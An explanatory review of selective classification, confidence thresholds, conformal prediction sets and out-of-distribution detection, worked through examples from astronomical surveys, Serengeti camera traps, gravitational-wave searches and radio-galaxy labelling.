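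The best pairs depend on the measure of success. Reviewing the cases nearest 0.5 maximises accuracy. Muric and Minton mainly use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and purity. The best single cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 score the classifier can reach, so it is never above 0.5. The most useful cases to review also generally lie lower than they do for accuracy.

Researchers tested 900 pairs of thresholds on simulated batches of 10,000 cases. In the main simulation, half the probabilities clustered around 0.88 and half around 0.12. Having experts review 20% of cases gave an F1 score of about 0.93, compared with about 0.88 when the same classifier decided every case. Reviewing more cases brought diminishing gains.

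Muric and Minton also applied the method to scores from their company's system for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. However, they had no true labels for these records, so they calculated F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. An overconfident classifier would have produced an equally high F1, so the result shows that few scores fell in the middle of the range, but not that the confident ones were right.

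### When a stricter threshold helps

According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions never falls as the confidence threshold rises if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which the classifier is right more often than it is above that range.

Raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy only if the candidates it removes were classified less accurately than those that remain. This is because the accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracies of the two groups. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 candidates with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, but only 80 of the 100 above 0.9, because it misclassifies satellite trails with high confidence. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 93.6% to 80%.

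Doku acknowledges that the theorem requires little more than that higher confidence go with higher accuracy. A team can use it as a check by grouping labelled cases by confidence and looking for a group that is more accurate than the cases with higher confidence. Doku found no such group among 10,000 hospital stays that a program assigned to care pathways. Stricter thresholds worked as intended there, but left few stays to be assigned automatically.

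| Confidence threshold | Automated share | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Abstention worked less well when Doku trained a program on early film ratings and tested it on later ones. Doku measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings for the user and the film. Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035. Some users with many old ratings have since changed their tastes, which a count of ratings cannot detect.

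Resetting the thresholds with recent data did not help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Measuring disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error to 1.001 with 25% left out. These differences are small and come from a single dataset, so they modestly support Doku's broader claim that confidence measures based on the amount of past data fail when the world changes.

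### What a low average error can hide

Even without inversion zones, a classifier can have a low selective risk and still fail to identify any of the real objects that belong in the catalogue. If it decides only the most confident 90% of the 100,000 candidates above, all 90,000 decisions are rejections. Only 90 of them are wrong, so the selective risk is 0.1%. But those 90 are real objects, and the other 3,650 real objects, 98% of the total, go to reviewers.

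Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers the average error over all automated cases. When real objects are rare, a program that rejects every candidate would easily meet a 1% target. Geifman and El-Yaniv list separate control of the two kinds of error as future work. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* partly addresses the problem by setting a separate limit on the share of each class that may go undecided. A catalogue team can also report, for each class, how many objects the classifier got right, got wrong and left to reviewers.

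### Automating the Serengeti's camera traps

Ecologists were early to try abstention on a large scale. Their camera traps, which take pictures when triggered by an animal's heat or movement, produce far more images than people can label. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) used 3.2 million images that volunteers had already labelled. The images came from 225 cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park and include 48 species.

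One neural network separated empty images from those with animals, and a group of networks then identified the species. When the species networks decided every image, they were 94.9% accurate against experts' labels, compared with 96.6% for volunteers. Abstaining whenever confidence was below 43% brought the networks up to the volunteers' level, with 97.2% of animal images still automated. Since 75% of all images are empty, Norouzzadeh and colleagues calculated the total as

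75% × 100% + 25% × 97.2% = 99.3%

The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that 99.3% of images can be automated at volunteer-level accuracy is weaker than it looks. Only the species networks can abstain. The first network, which separates empty images from those with animals, classifies every image. It was 96.8% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each. The team had no expert labels for this step, so they compared the network's output with volunteers' labels and assumed that the volunteers were 96.6% accurate on this step too.

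If the first network makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of image, then out of 1,000,000 images it passes on 242,000 with animals and 24,000 empty ones. About 9% of the images reaching the species networks are therefore empty, and each gets a species name unless the networks abstain. An animal image must be classified correctly at both steps, so its chance of a correct label is about 93.5% (96.8% × 96.6%). The true figures may be better, because volunteers labelled bursts of images together and some frames labelled as animals were empty.

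The species step is a good example of a risk-coverage curve. The 2017 version of the paper by Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues adds a much stricter threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Share of animal images automated | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 94.9% |
| 43% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| 99% | 66.1% | 99.8% |

By subtraction, the networks were wrong about roughly 64% of the images below 43% confidence, so those were worth reviewing. They were also wrong about 10% of the images between 43% and 99%, so people would find about one error for every ten of these they reviewed. A project should have people check these images too if avoiding one wrong species is worth more than ten reviews, although this would reduce the automated share of all images from 99.3% to about 91.5%. Counting animals was harder, and the networks could match the volunteers' 90% accuracy on only 44.5% of animal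 images.

The averages also obscure poor accuracy on rare species. Wildebeest, zebras and Thomson's gazelles account for 63% of the bursts with animals, while more than 20 other species together make up about 1%. One network's accuracy for rhinoceroses was close to zero in a test. Showing the network rare species more often during training raised this to about 80% but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The original network's labels would therefore be unsuitable for a rhinoceros survey, although a study of the Serengeti's grazing herds could use them.

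### The same classifiers at new sites

Norouzzadeh and colleagues kept each burst of images entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the networks could not score well by memorising near-identical frames. But the same cameras supplied both sets, so the test backgrounds also appeared in training. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes sharing cameras between the two sets as common practice.

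Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at the same locations and at nine new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the images to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The species were the same and about equally common in both groups, so the change of scene was probably responsible. Accuracy can fall "catastrophically" in a different region, where some species are also new, according to Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*.

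These error rates are for networks that decided every image, so it is unclear how many of the extra mistakes a confidence threshold would have caught. But a threshold chosen at the old locations isn't guaranteed to keep the error rate as low at new ones. With the 43% threshold from the Serengeti, a network could classify just as many images automatically elsewhere, but with a much higher error rate.

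Newer models learn from huge collections of images and text, and can identify species at a site without labelled examples from it. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found that two such approaches did about as well as the best conventionally trained classifier, at both familiar and new locations.

Accuracy still varies widely between camera traps. In the largest recent test, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*) ran BioCLIP 2, a model that can classify more than 800,000 species, on images from 546 camera traps. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 traps but was only 50% to 80% at another 162. The test was easier than real use in some ways, because the model chose from a list of species known to occur at each site, and the main results leave out empty images and species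 with fewer than ten images in a period.

Retraining a model on a site's own images can lower its accuracy there. Jeon and colleagues retrained a model on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the following period, usually about a month. Accuracy fell at all 20 cameras they report in detail, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. Each camera had few images of most species, and both the animals and the background changed from one period to the next.

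Adjusting only a small part of the model and giving rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. At one such camera, accuracy rose from 62% to 89%. At five of the 20 cameras, this method still did worse than no retraining.

Jeon and colleagues say that predicting whether a model will work at a new site is an open question. An ecologist therefore has to label some images from each site before choosing a threshold for it, and label more as the seasons change.

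## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction gives each object a prediction set, whereas a confidence threshold gives it one class or none. A prediction set is a list of possible classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage, which in the selective classification literature means the share of objects classified automatically. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed the method, which dates from the late 1990s. It works with any classifier, even one whose scores are not calibrated.

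### Building the sets

Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. It has four steps.

1. Hold out *n* labelled objects that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each one, measure how badly its true class fits. A common measure is 1 minus the classifier's score for that class. The literature calls this the nonconformity score; "misfit" is shorter.
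3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new object, list every class whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

Suppose a team wants 90% coverage and has 19 held-out objects, with these misfits:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.34, 0.41, 0.49, 0.60, 0.85

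The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is 0.60 and a set contains every class that scores at least 0.40. Three new objects get the following sets.

| Object | Supernova | Active galaxy | Cataclysmic variable | Prediction set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Supernova |
| B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.04 | Supernova, active galaxy |
| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Empty |

The team can classify A automatically and should send B and C to an expert. For B, the expert only has to decide between two classes, perhaps by checking whether the source lies at the centre of its galaxy. For C, no class fits well enough, so the expert has to classify it without a shortlist.

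Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat a set with two labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. But an empty set can also result from ambiguity, and C's set is empty because the classifier split its score among three known classes. At 80% coverage the cut-off drops to 0.41, and B's set is empty too. At 95% the cut-off rises to 0.85, and C's set contains all three classes.

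### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the held-out objects and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Then

1 − α ≤ P(true class is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The upper limit also assumes that no two misfits are equal.

The example shows why this works. When the new object's misfit for its true class is sorted with the 19 others, it is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. The set includes the true class if that misfit is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

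The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but the prediction sets are less useful. In *Calibrating gravitational-wave search algorithms with conformal prediction* (2024), Ashton, Colombo and colleagues simulated a cosmic-ray detector and replaced the misfit for the cosmic-ray class with random numbers. Almost all the background noise then received both labels, and several obvious cosmic rays received none.

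The probability is an average over possible held-out samples, and a team has only one sample. With 19 held-out objects, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. With 1,000, the true coverage is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

The probability is also an average over new objects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects belong to a rare class. If the sets contain the true class for 9,000 of the 9,900 common objects and for none of the rare ones, coverage is still 90%. The guarantee doesn't apply to each class or each object separately, so coverage may also be much lower for faint objects than for bright ones. Araz and Spannowsky cite results showing that, without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for every possible input generally makes the sets too large to be useful.

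Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. It fails if the new objects are fainter than the held-out ones, or if another instrument observed them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee also does not extend to inputs outside the range of the held-out data. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), at a nominal coverage of 90%, 77.5% of spectra from classes missing from the training data received a single label, which was necessarily wrong.

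### A separate cut-off for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction protects rare classes by calculating each class's cut-off only from held-out members of that class. If every class has 90% coverage, so does the whole sample.

Each cut-off depends on only one class, so the guarantee also holds when the base rate changes, provided the members of each class look the same as before. A team can therefore calibrate on a labelled sample in which real objects are over-represented, without correcting for the base rate.

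The drawback is that every class needs at least 1/α − 1 held-out members, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so there is no cut-off and the class goes into every object's set. Even with the minimum number, coverage is unreliable. With nine members, the worst-fitting one determines the cut-off, and there is a 13% chance that the true coverage for that class is below 80%.

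*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes a compromise for problems with many rare classes, which is to guarantee the average coverage across classes. Rare classes count as much as common ones in this average, but the coverage of a single class can still fall below the target.

### Coverage and purity in a gravitational-wave search

Gravitational-wave detectors pick up faint ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Several search programs analyse the same data and assign each candidate a false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as strong. Their results often differ, so Ashton and colleagues tested whether class-conditional sets could put four of the programs on a common scale.

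Ashton and colleagues took candidates from a trial that added simulated signals to a replay of real detector data. Developers were still adjusting the programs, so the false-alarm rates were unreliable. The misfit for "signal" was the false-alarm rate, and for "noise" it was the inverse of that rate. They used half of each program's candidates to calculate the cut-offs and the other half to test them. For all four programs, coverage matched the chosen level.

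This shows that the method can correct badly adjusted programs, but the cut-offs would not carry over to a real search. The trial contained far more signals than a real search would, which distorted at least one program's false-alarm rates. The detectors' sensitivity also changes during an observing run.

At a 1% error rate, class-conditional coverage means that 99% of real signals have "signal" in their prediction sets. A user who keeps every candidate whose set includes "signal" therefore gets a catalogue that is 99% complete for the candidates examined. Ashton and colleagues suggest that this catalogue would also be at least 99% real, but the guarantee does not limit how much noise it contains, because the set for a noise candidate can include both labels. The difference between completeness and purity was easy to miss in the trial, where most candidates were simulated signals.

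Keeping only candidates whose prediction set contains just the label "real" makes the catalogue purer, but most entries can still be false when real objects are rare. In the earlier survey of 1,000,000 objects with 1,000 real ones, 99% coverage allows 9,990 of the 999,000 other objects to have sets that omit their true class. If those sets all contain only "real", the catalogue has 9,990 false entries and at most 1,000 real ones, so its purity is at most about 9%.

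For problems with two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate among objects with a single label:

error rate = (α − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single-label sets

An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right, so the remaining errors are all in single-label sets. If α is 10%, and 5% of sets are empty and 60% have one label, then 5/60 (8.3%) of the single-label sets are wrong. A team can estimate this error rate without knowing the new objects' true classes, although the estimate is less precise when the held-out sample is small. But like selective risk, the rate is an average over both labels, so it does not give the share of false entries in the catalogue.

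### Six kinds of transient

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey in California, finds objects that suddenly appear or brighten. *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (Sasli, Fontinele Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, a program that classifies these objects from their changing brightness and from catalogue data about their surroundings. FLARE produces class-conditional prediction sets, and the team tested the program on 10,497 objects whose classes astronomers had already determined from spectra.

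With a target coverage of 90%, the sets contained the true class for 90.2% of objects, and 78.9% of objects received a single label. At most 12% of the single labels were wrong, which would be the case if every set that missed the true class had only one label. Coverage varied somewhat between classes.

| Class | Objects | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type Ia supernovae | 7,159 | 89.8% |
| Core-collapse supernovae | 2,559 | 91.1% |
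| Cataclysmic variables | 304 | 89.8% |
| Active galaxies | 251 | 90.0% |
| Superluminous supernovae | 156 | 96.8% |
| Tidal disruption events | 68 | 86.8% |

The largest shortfall is for tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart. The sets missed the true class for nine of the 68 events, about two more than 90% coverage would allow. With so few events, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 77% to 93%.

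A simple held-out sample would have contained seven tidal disruption events, two fewer than the minimum needed for calibration. Sasli and colleagues instead trained the classifier five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the training data. This let them use every object for calibration, with a score from a model that had not trained on it. They do not claim a formal guarantee for this procedure.

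Some classes are hard to separate by brightness alone. Superluminous supernovae received an average of 1.7 labels, typically their own class and core-collapse supernovae. A spectrum can settle such cases, and the prediction set shows the astronomer which classes to distinguish.

Separate cut-offs can also exclude the top-scoring class from the prediction set. If real Type Ia supernovae usually score above 0.9, a score of 0.55 may be too low for that class, while 0.20 may be normal for a tidal disruption event. An object with both scores could get the single label "tidal disruption event", even though the classifier gave the supernova class a higher score. A team that accepts single labels automatically should check that each is the top-scoring class. Sasli and colleagues suggest taking spectra of objects whose sets exclude the top-scoring class.

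Sasli and colleagues calibrated the main classifier on up to 100 days of observations per object. When they gave it only the first five days, its 90% prediction sets contained the true class for 55% of objects. A version trained on five-day data had 91% coverage, so the working system now uses one of four versions, depending on how long ZTF has been observing the object.

Coverage also fell with a subtler change in the data, denser brightness records. On Fritz, the platform where ZTF astronomers save and review objects, the median was 93 detections per object, compared with 26 in the test data, and the main classifier's 90% sets had 83% coverage. FLARE posts a classification on Fritz only if the 90% set has a single label, or if all its labels are types of supernova, in which case it posts "supernova". With the main classifier, this rule relies on sets that miss the true class 17% of the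 time instead of 10%. Sasli and colleagues acknowledge that the sets need to be recalibrated with Fritz data.

Neither test includes objects that astronomers never classified. In the catalogue that supplied the labels, 81% of the brighter objects had a spectroscopic class, compared with 41% of the fainter ones. Coverage measured on the labelled objects may therefore overstate coverage on the unlabelled ones, which are the objects that need a classifier.

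### When experts disagree about the true class

For some objects, no later observation can establish the true class. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, studied galaxies with jets that emit radio waves. Astronomers sort these by eye into FRI, which grow fainter with distance from the centre, FRII, which have bright spots near their outer ends, and hybrids, which have one side of each type.

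Teams often use the majority vote as the true label, but conformal prediction then guarantees coverage of the majority vote only. Suppose three of five experts label every image in a sample FRI and the other two label it FRII. Sets containing only FRI cover the majority label 100% of the time but the experts' individual labels only 60% of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) found such a gap for photographs of skin conditions in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. Sets calibrated for 72% coverage of the majority label fell short by an average of 10% when measured against the dermatologists' opinions.

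Stutz and colleagues address this with Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which randomly draws a label for each held-out image in proportion to the experts' votes. An image that three experts label FRI and two label FRII becomes FRI in about 60% of draws and FRII in the rest. Drawing once per image preserves the full guarantee of 1 − α, but the sets depend on which labels happen to be drawn. Averaging over many draws makes the sets more stable but weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, so sets built for 90% coverage are guaranteed only 80%. The proof of the stronger guarantee fails because repeated copies of the same image are not exchangeable with a new one. In their tests, actual coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

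Stutz and colleagues can nearly restore the original guarantee by setting aside some of the held-out images for a further correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a different statistic for the same problem. Walls and colleagues had too few images to set more aside, so they made 100 draws, built a prediction set from each, and combined the sets to include every class that appeared in any of them. Each set meets the guarantee, so the combined set does too, although it may be larger.

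The team asked 14 radio astronomers to label 1,256 images. Eight responded, and their labels combined with the original catalogue labels averaged 4.7 per image. The team held out an eighth of the images for calibration. These included only about four hybrids, too few to set a separate cut-off for that class at 90% coverage.

The prediction sets were very sensitive to the chosen coverage. At 84%, nearly all test images had a single label, but at 85% a substantial share had two or three. If a team sent every image with more than one label to an expert, this one-point increase in coverage would sharply increase its workload.

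Walls and colleagues attribute this partly to how the astronomers labelled unclear images. Several said they chose FRII by default when an image was too blurred to judge. Their votes therefore often agreed on images they were unsure about, so random draws from those votes could not reflect their uncertainty. This could make the prediction sets too small and push coverage below the target, but nobody can check this without knowing the images' true classes.

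Set size also correlated only weakly (0.30) with how much the astronomers disagreed. Walls and colleagues conclude that the method is severely limited for this kind of classification because suitable labels are hard to obtain. They suggest collecting more labels per image and asking astronomers to record how sure they are, but acknowledge that the shortage of expert labels is the main reason for automating the work.

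## Objects unlike anything in the training data

Confidence thresholds and prediction sets both use a classifier's scores for the classes in its training data. An object that belongs to none of those classes still gets a score for each one, and one of those scores can be high.

### Ambiguous objects and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be wrong about an object because the evidence fits more than one known class, or because the object is out-of-distribution, meaning that its kind is missing from the training data. Machine-learning papers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for doubt due to ambiguous evidence and "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt due to gaps in what the model has learned.

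Stars near the boundary between two spectral types are ambiguous because astronomers define the types by dividing a continuous range of temperatures. Stars just either side of a dividing line look much alike. Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, found that about 80% of their best network's errors among stars were between adjacent types. Another million training spectra might help a network place the boundary more precisely, but these stars would still be close to it. Less noisy spectra of the stars themselves would be more useful.

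ASTRANet, a program that classifies spectra of objects that suddenly appear or brighten, gave AT 2024uln a 93% probability of being a cataclysmic variable. The object is a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole sends a jet towards Earth, and the training data contained no blazars. Adding labelled blazars to the training data could correct this mistake, but adding more spectra of the existing classes probably would not.

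The high score is possible because most classifiers only compare the known classes with one another. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class, then converts it to a share of the total:

score for class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose one object has raw scores of 5, 1 and 1 for three classes, and another has −5, −9 and −9. The second object matches every class far worse, but both get a top score of 0.96, because that score depends only on the differences between raw scores. Calibration doesn't solve this, since the labelled objects used for it usually come from the known classes too.

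This kind of classification is called closed-set recognition. According to *Morphology of Radio Sources in Representation Space* (2026), radio surveys most likely contain galaxy shapes missing from current training sets, so their classifiers should ideally also recognise unknown classes (open-set recognition).

### Dropout, ensembles and distance

Monte Carlo dropout is used to look for unfamiliar objects by classifying every object many times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. An ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained networks instead. Both methods rely on the assumption that predictions will agree on familiar objects and vary on unfamiliar ones, where the training data did little to determine the answer.

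Researchers use entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, to separate disagreement from ambiguity. With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Three invented objects show how this works with an ensemble of two networks. The percentages are the probabilities of one of the two classes.

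| Object | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Star between two types | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object, networks differ | 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar object, networks agree | 93% | 93% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both the star and the first unfamiliar object, but the networks disagree strongly only about the unfamiliar object. The last object does not appear uncertain, because both networks make the same mistake.

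Distance and density measures use the embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes from each object before choosing a class, rather than the final scores. A distance measure calculates how far the object lies from the centre of each class, usually in units of that class's spread. A density measure is based on how many training objects lie nearby, so it can also pick out an object in an empty region between classes.

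Dropout needs only one trained network, but making 100 passes per object takes roughly 100 times as much computation as making one. An ensemble of six networks needs six rounds of training and six passes per object. Calculating a distance takes a single pass and a comparison with stored class centres, while some density measures must search the stored training objects. *Estimating Uncertainty in Galaxy Morphology Classification* (Cheng, Wang and Luo, 2026) describes training small add-on networks to predict several kinds of uncertainty from an existing classifier's embeddings, which avoids repeated passes.

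None of these methods measures unfamiliarity directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an uncertain prediction may mean only that an object is ambiguous, and that an object far from the others may be an unusual member of a known class. They argue that larger networks, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not fix this problem. A method can also miss an object that is unfamiliar. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that a measure based on small changes to a network's parameters can fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes.

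### Bayesian approximations for 40 million spectra

The 4MOST instrument can observe up to 2,436 objects at once and will collect up to 40 million spectra in its first five years. Barton and colleagues compared ways of estimating how uncertain the classification of each spectrum is. In principle, a Bayesian neural network would average its predictions over every setting of its parameters that is plausible given the training data. That would take far too much computation, so practical methods approximate the average.

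Monte Carlo dropout is one approximation. Another is variational inference, which learns a range of values for each parameter instead of a single value. The team also tested a Dirichlet network, which predicts a distribution of possible class probabilities in one pass. They trained and tested all the methods on 260,000 spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), divided equally among 13 classes.

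| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Training time | Time per spectrum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network | 91.5% | 1.8% | 95 s | 0.012 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 92.6% | 1.8% | 436 s | 0.85 ms |
| Variational inference, best version | 91.4% | 2.2% | 1,365 s | 0.61 ms |
| Dirichlet network | 87.9% | 5.5% | 223 s | 0.029 ms |

The Dirichlet network did worst, and its measure of epistemic uncertainty was a poor indicator of which predictions were right. Barton and colleagues attribute this to the rigid form of the distribution it has to use. Variational inference took the longest to train and was no more accurate than the ordinary network. Versions that also learned their prior (the assumed spread of parameter values before training) were only about 89% accurate. The ranking was the same on about 200,000 simulated 4MOST spectra.

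Dropout was about one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary network but no better calibrated. The computing time it needs is manageable for spectra. At these speeds, one graphics processor would need about 9.5 hours to classify 40 million spectra with 100 passes each, compared with eight minutes for the ordinary network.

All the test spectra belonged to classes in the training data. SDSS has 181 subclasses, and the team used only the 13 with more than 20,000 objects each. The results are therefore evidence about noisy and ambiguous spectra, but it is unclear whether dropout would flag a spectrum from one of the other 168 subclasses.

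### Galaxy shapes left out of training

Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a network on images of galaxies in nine shape classes, including rings, bars and spirals. They then tested it on about 52,000 images from those classes and 15,000 from groups left out of training, mostly merging and irregular galaxies.

In the paper's main method, the network learns a central point for each of the nine classes during training, and an image's score for a class depends on how close its embedding is to that point. An image far from all nine points is probably unfamiliar. The method reduced the calibration error on known classes from 0.95% to 0.26%. Adding dropout with 50 passes gave an error of 0.33%, so the extra computation did not improve calibration further.

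The team measured detection by setting a threshold that let through 95% of familiar images and counting how many unfamiliar ones it stopped. The distance-based network stopped nearly 90% more unfamiliar images than an ordinary one. This gain is relative, so its practical value depends on how many the ordinary network stopped. If the ordinary network stopped 20%, for example, the distance-based one would stop about 38% and still assign the rest to known classes.

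The test also included fewer ambiguous galaxies than a survey would. For five of the nine classes, Prakash and colleagues used only images on which at least 86% of volunteers had agreed. Many galaxies in a survey would lie between the known classes, which would make them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar galaxies.

### Spectra disguised as known classes

Unfamiliar objects are hardest to detect when they closely resemble a known class. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* tests an ensemble of six networks on 289 spectra from 11 classes left out of training, such as blazars, novae and the afterglows of gamma-ray bursts. The networks sort spectra into seven classes, with 87% accuracy on known kinds of object.

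The usual warnings can fail, as they did for the blazar AT 2024uln. Its spectrum is blue and nearly featureless, much like that of a cataclysmic variable at the wavelengths observed. All six networks classified it as a cataclysmic variable, with an average probability of 92.7% and a spread of only 4.9 percentage points. Its prediction set at 95% coverage contained only that class, and its embedding lay within the normal range for the class. ASTRANet classified 10 of the 11 blazar spectra the same way.

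Prediction sets did little better across the whole test. At 90% coverage, 89% of spectra from known classes and 77.5% of those from unseen classes received a single label. Some of the wrong labels given to spectra from unseen classes were close to correct, because about a quarter of these spectra came from novae, which are cataclysmic variables in eruption.

At 80% coverage, 40% of spectra from unseen classes received an empty set of labels. The other 60% received at least one wrong label, and known spectra can have empty sets too. If 100 of 10,000 spectra came from unseen classes, about 40 of them would have empty sets, along with up to 1,980 (a fifth) of the known spectra.

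The ASTRANet team also calculated 16 anomaly scores for each spectrum and grouped them by type. For each group, they set a threshold that flagged 1% of known spectra and counted how many unseen spectra it flagged.

| Scores used | Unseen spectra caught | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty | 22 of 289 | 7.6% |
| Mixed measures | 26 of 289 | 9.0% |
| Density | 80 of 289 | 27.7% |
| Distance | 86 of 289 | 29.8% |
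| All 16, combined by a trained program | 99 of 289 | 34.3% |
| All 16, after training on sample outliers | 238 of 289 | 82.4% |

A team that sends only uncertain spectra to experts would miss most of the spectra from unfamiliar objects. These would enter the catalogue under known classes, and some classes would receive more of them than others. ASTRANet labelled 149 of the 289 unfamiliar spectra as cataclysmic variables, one of its rarer classes.

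The 82.4% figure overstates how well the program would detect something entirely new. The team split the unseen spectra into five groups, each with a similar mix of classes, and trained the program on four groups before testing it on the fifth. When the program was tested on a nova, it had therefore usually been trained on other novae. The program that combined all 16 scores also learned from such examples. Only the four rows for single types of score used none, so the 29.8% from distance is the best evidence of how well a truly new class would be detected. Two classes had only one spectrum each, so the program could not train on other examples of them. It caught one of these spectra and missed the other.

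FLARE, the ZTF classifier, had similar trouble. The FLARE team tried two novelty scores on 53 objects from outside the classifier's classes. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, neither score flagged any of the 16 objects that shared no broader class with the training data. Prediction sets did help with one nova, whose set excluded FLARE's top choice, a Type Ia supernova.

Uncertainty is still a better guide than anomaly scores to mistakes among known classes. When the ASTRANet team left the least confident 10% of known spectra undecided, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 91.2%. An anomaly check alone would have missed 72% of those spectra, because their scores were below the team's threshold. The team therefore proposes checking both uncertainty and anomaly scores.

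- If confidence is high and the anomaly score is low, accept the class.
- If confidence is low and the anomaly score is low, send the spectrum for review.
- If the anomaly score is high, flag a possible new kind of object, whatever the confidence.

Even a good anomaly check produces many false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. In the example with 100 unseen spectra among 10,000, the distance scores would flag about 30 of the unseen spectra and 99 known ones.

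### Searching Hubble's archive for oddities

An anomaly search can rank objects by how strange they are and leave the classification to people. In *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) did this for the Hubble Space Telescope's archive with a program called AnomalyMatch.

The researchers began with three images of planet-forming discs seen edge-on and 128 ordinary images. The program AnomalyMatch learned from these and from unlabelled images. It was trained to give the same answer for an unlabelled image before and after heavy distortion. In a cycle called active learning, it then ranked new images by anomaly score, the researchers labelled some of the highest-ranked ones, and the program trained again. The high-scoring images also included merging galaxies and gravitational lenses, so the researchers widened the search to include them.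 The final training set had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

Scoring the whole archive took two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez used the scores only to rank the images and did not calibrate them. They took the top 5,000 images and removed duplicates, which left 1,339. O'Ryan then classified each one using its appearance and a literature search.

The inspection found 629 merging systems, 140 gravitational lenses and 35 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail long streams of gas. Another 43 objects did not fit any class, and 163 (12%) were ordinary. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) puts the number of true anomalies at more than 1,300, but removing the ordinary objects from the total of 1,339 leaves 1,176. The paper also reports that 811 of the 1,339 objects were absent from the literature.

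The 12% measures impurity at the very top of the ranking. The researchers inspected only about one image in 20,000, so the results do not show how many anomalies ranked lower. Large galaxies, for example, often filled the whole image and got low scores because little detail was visible.

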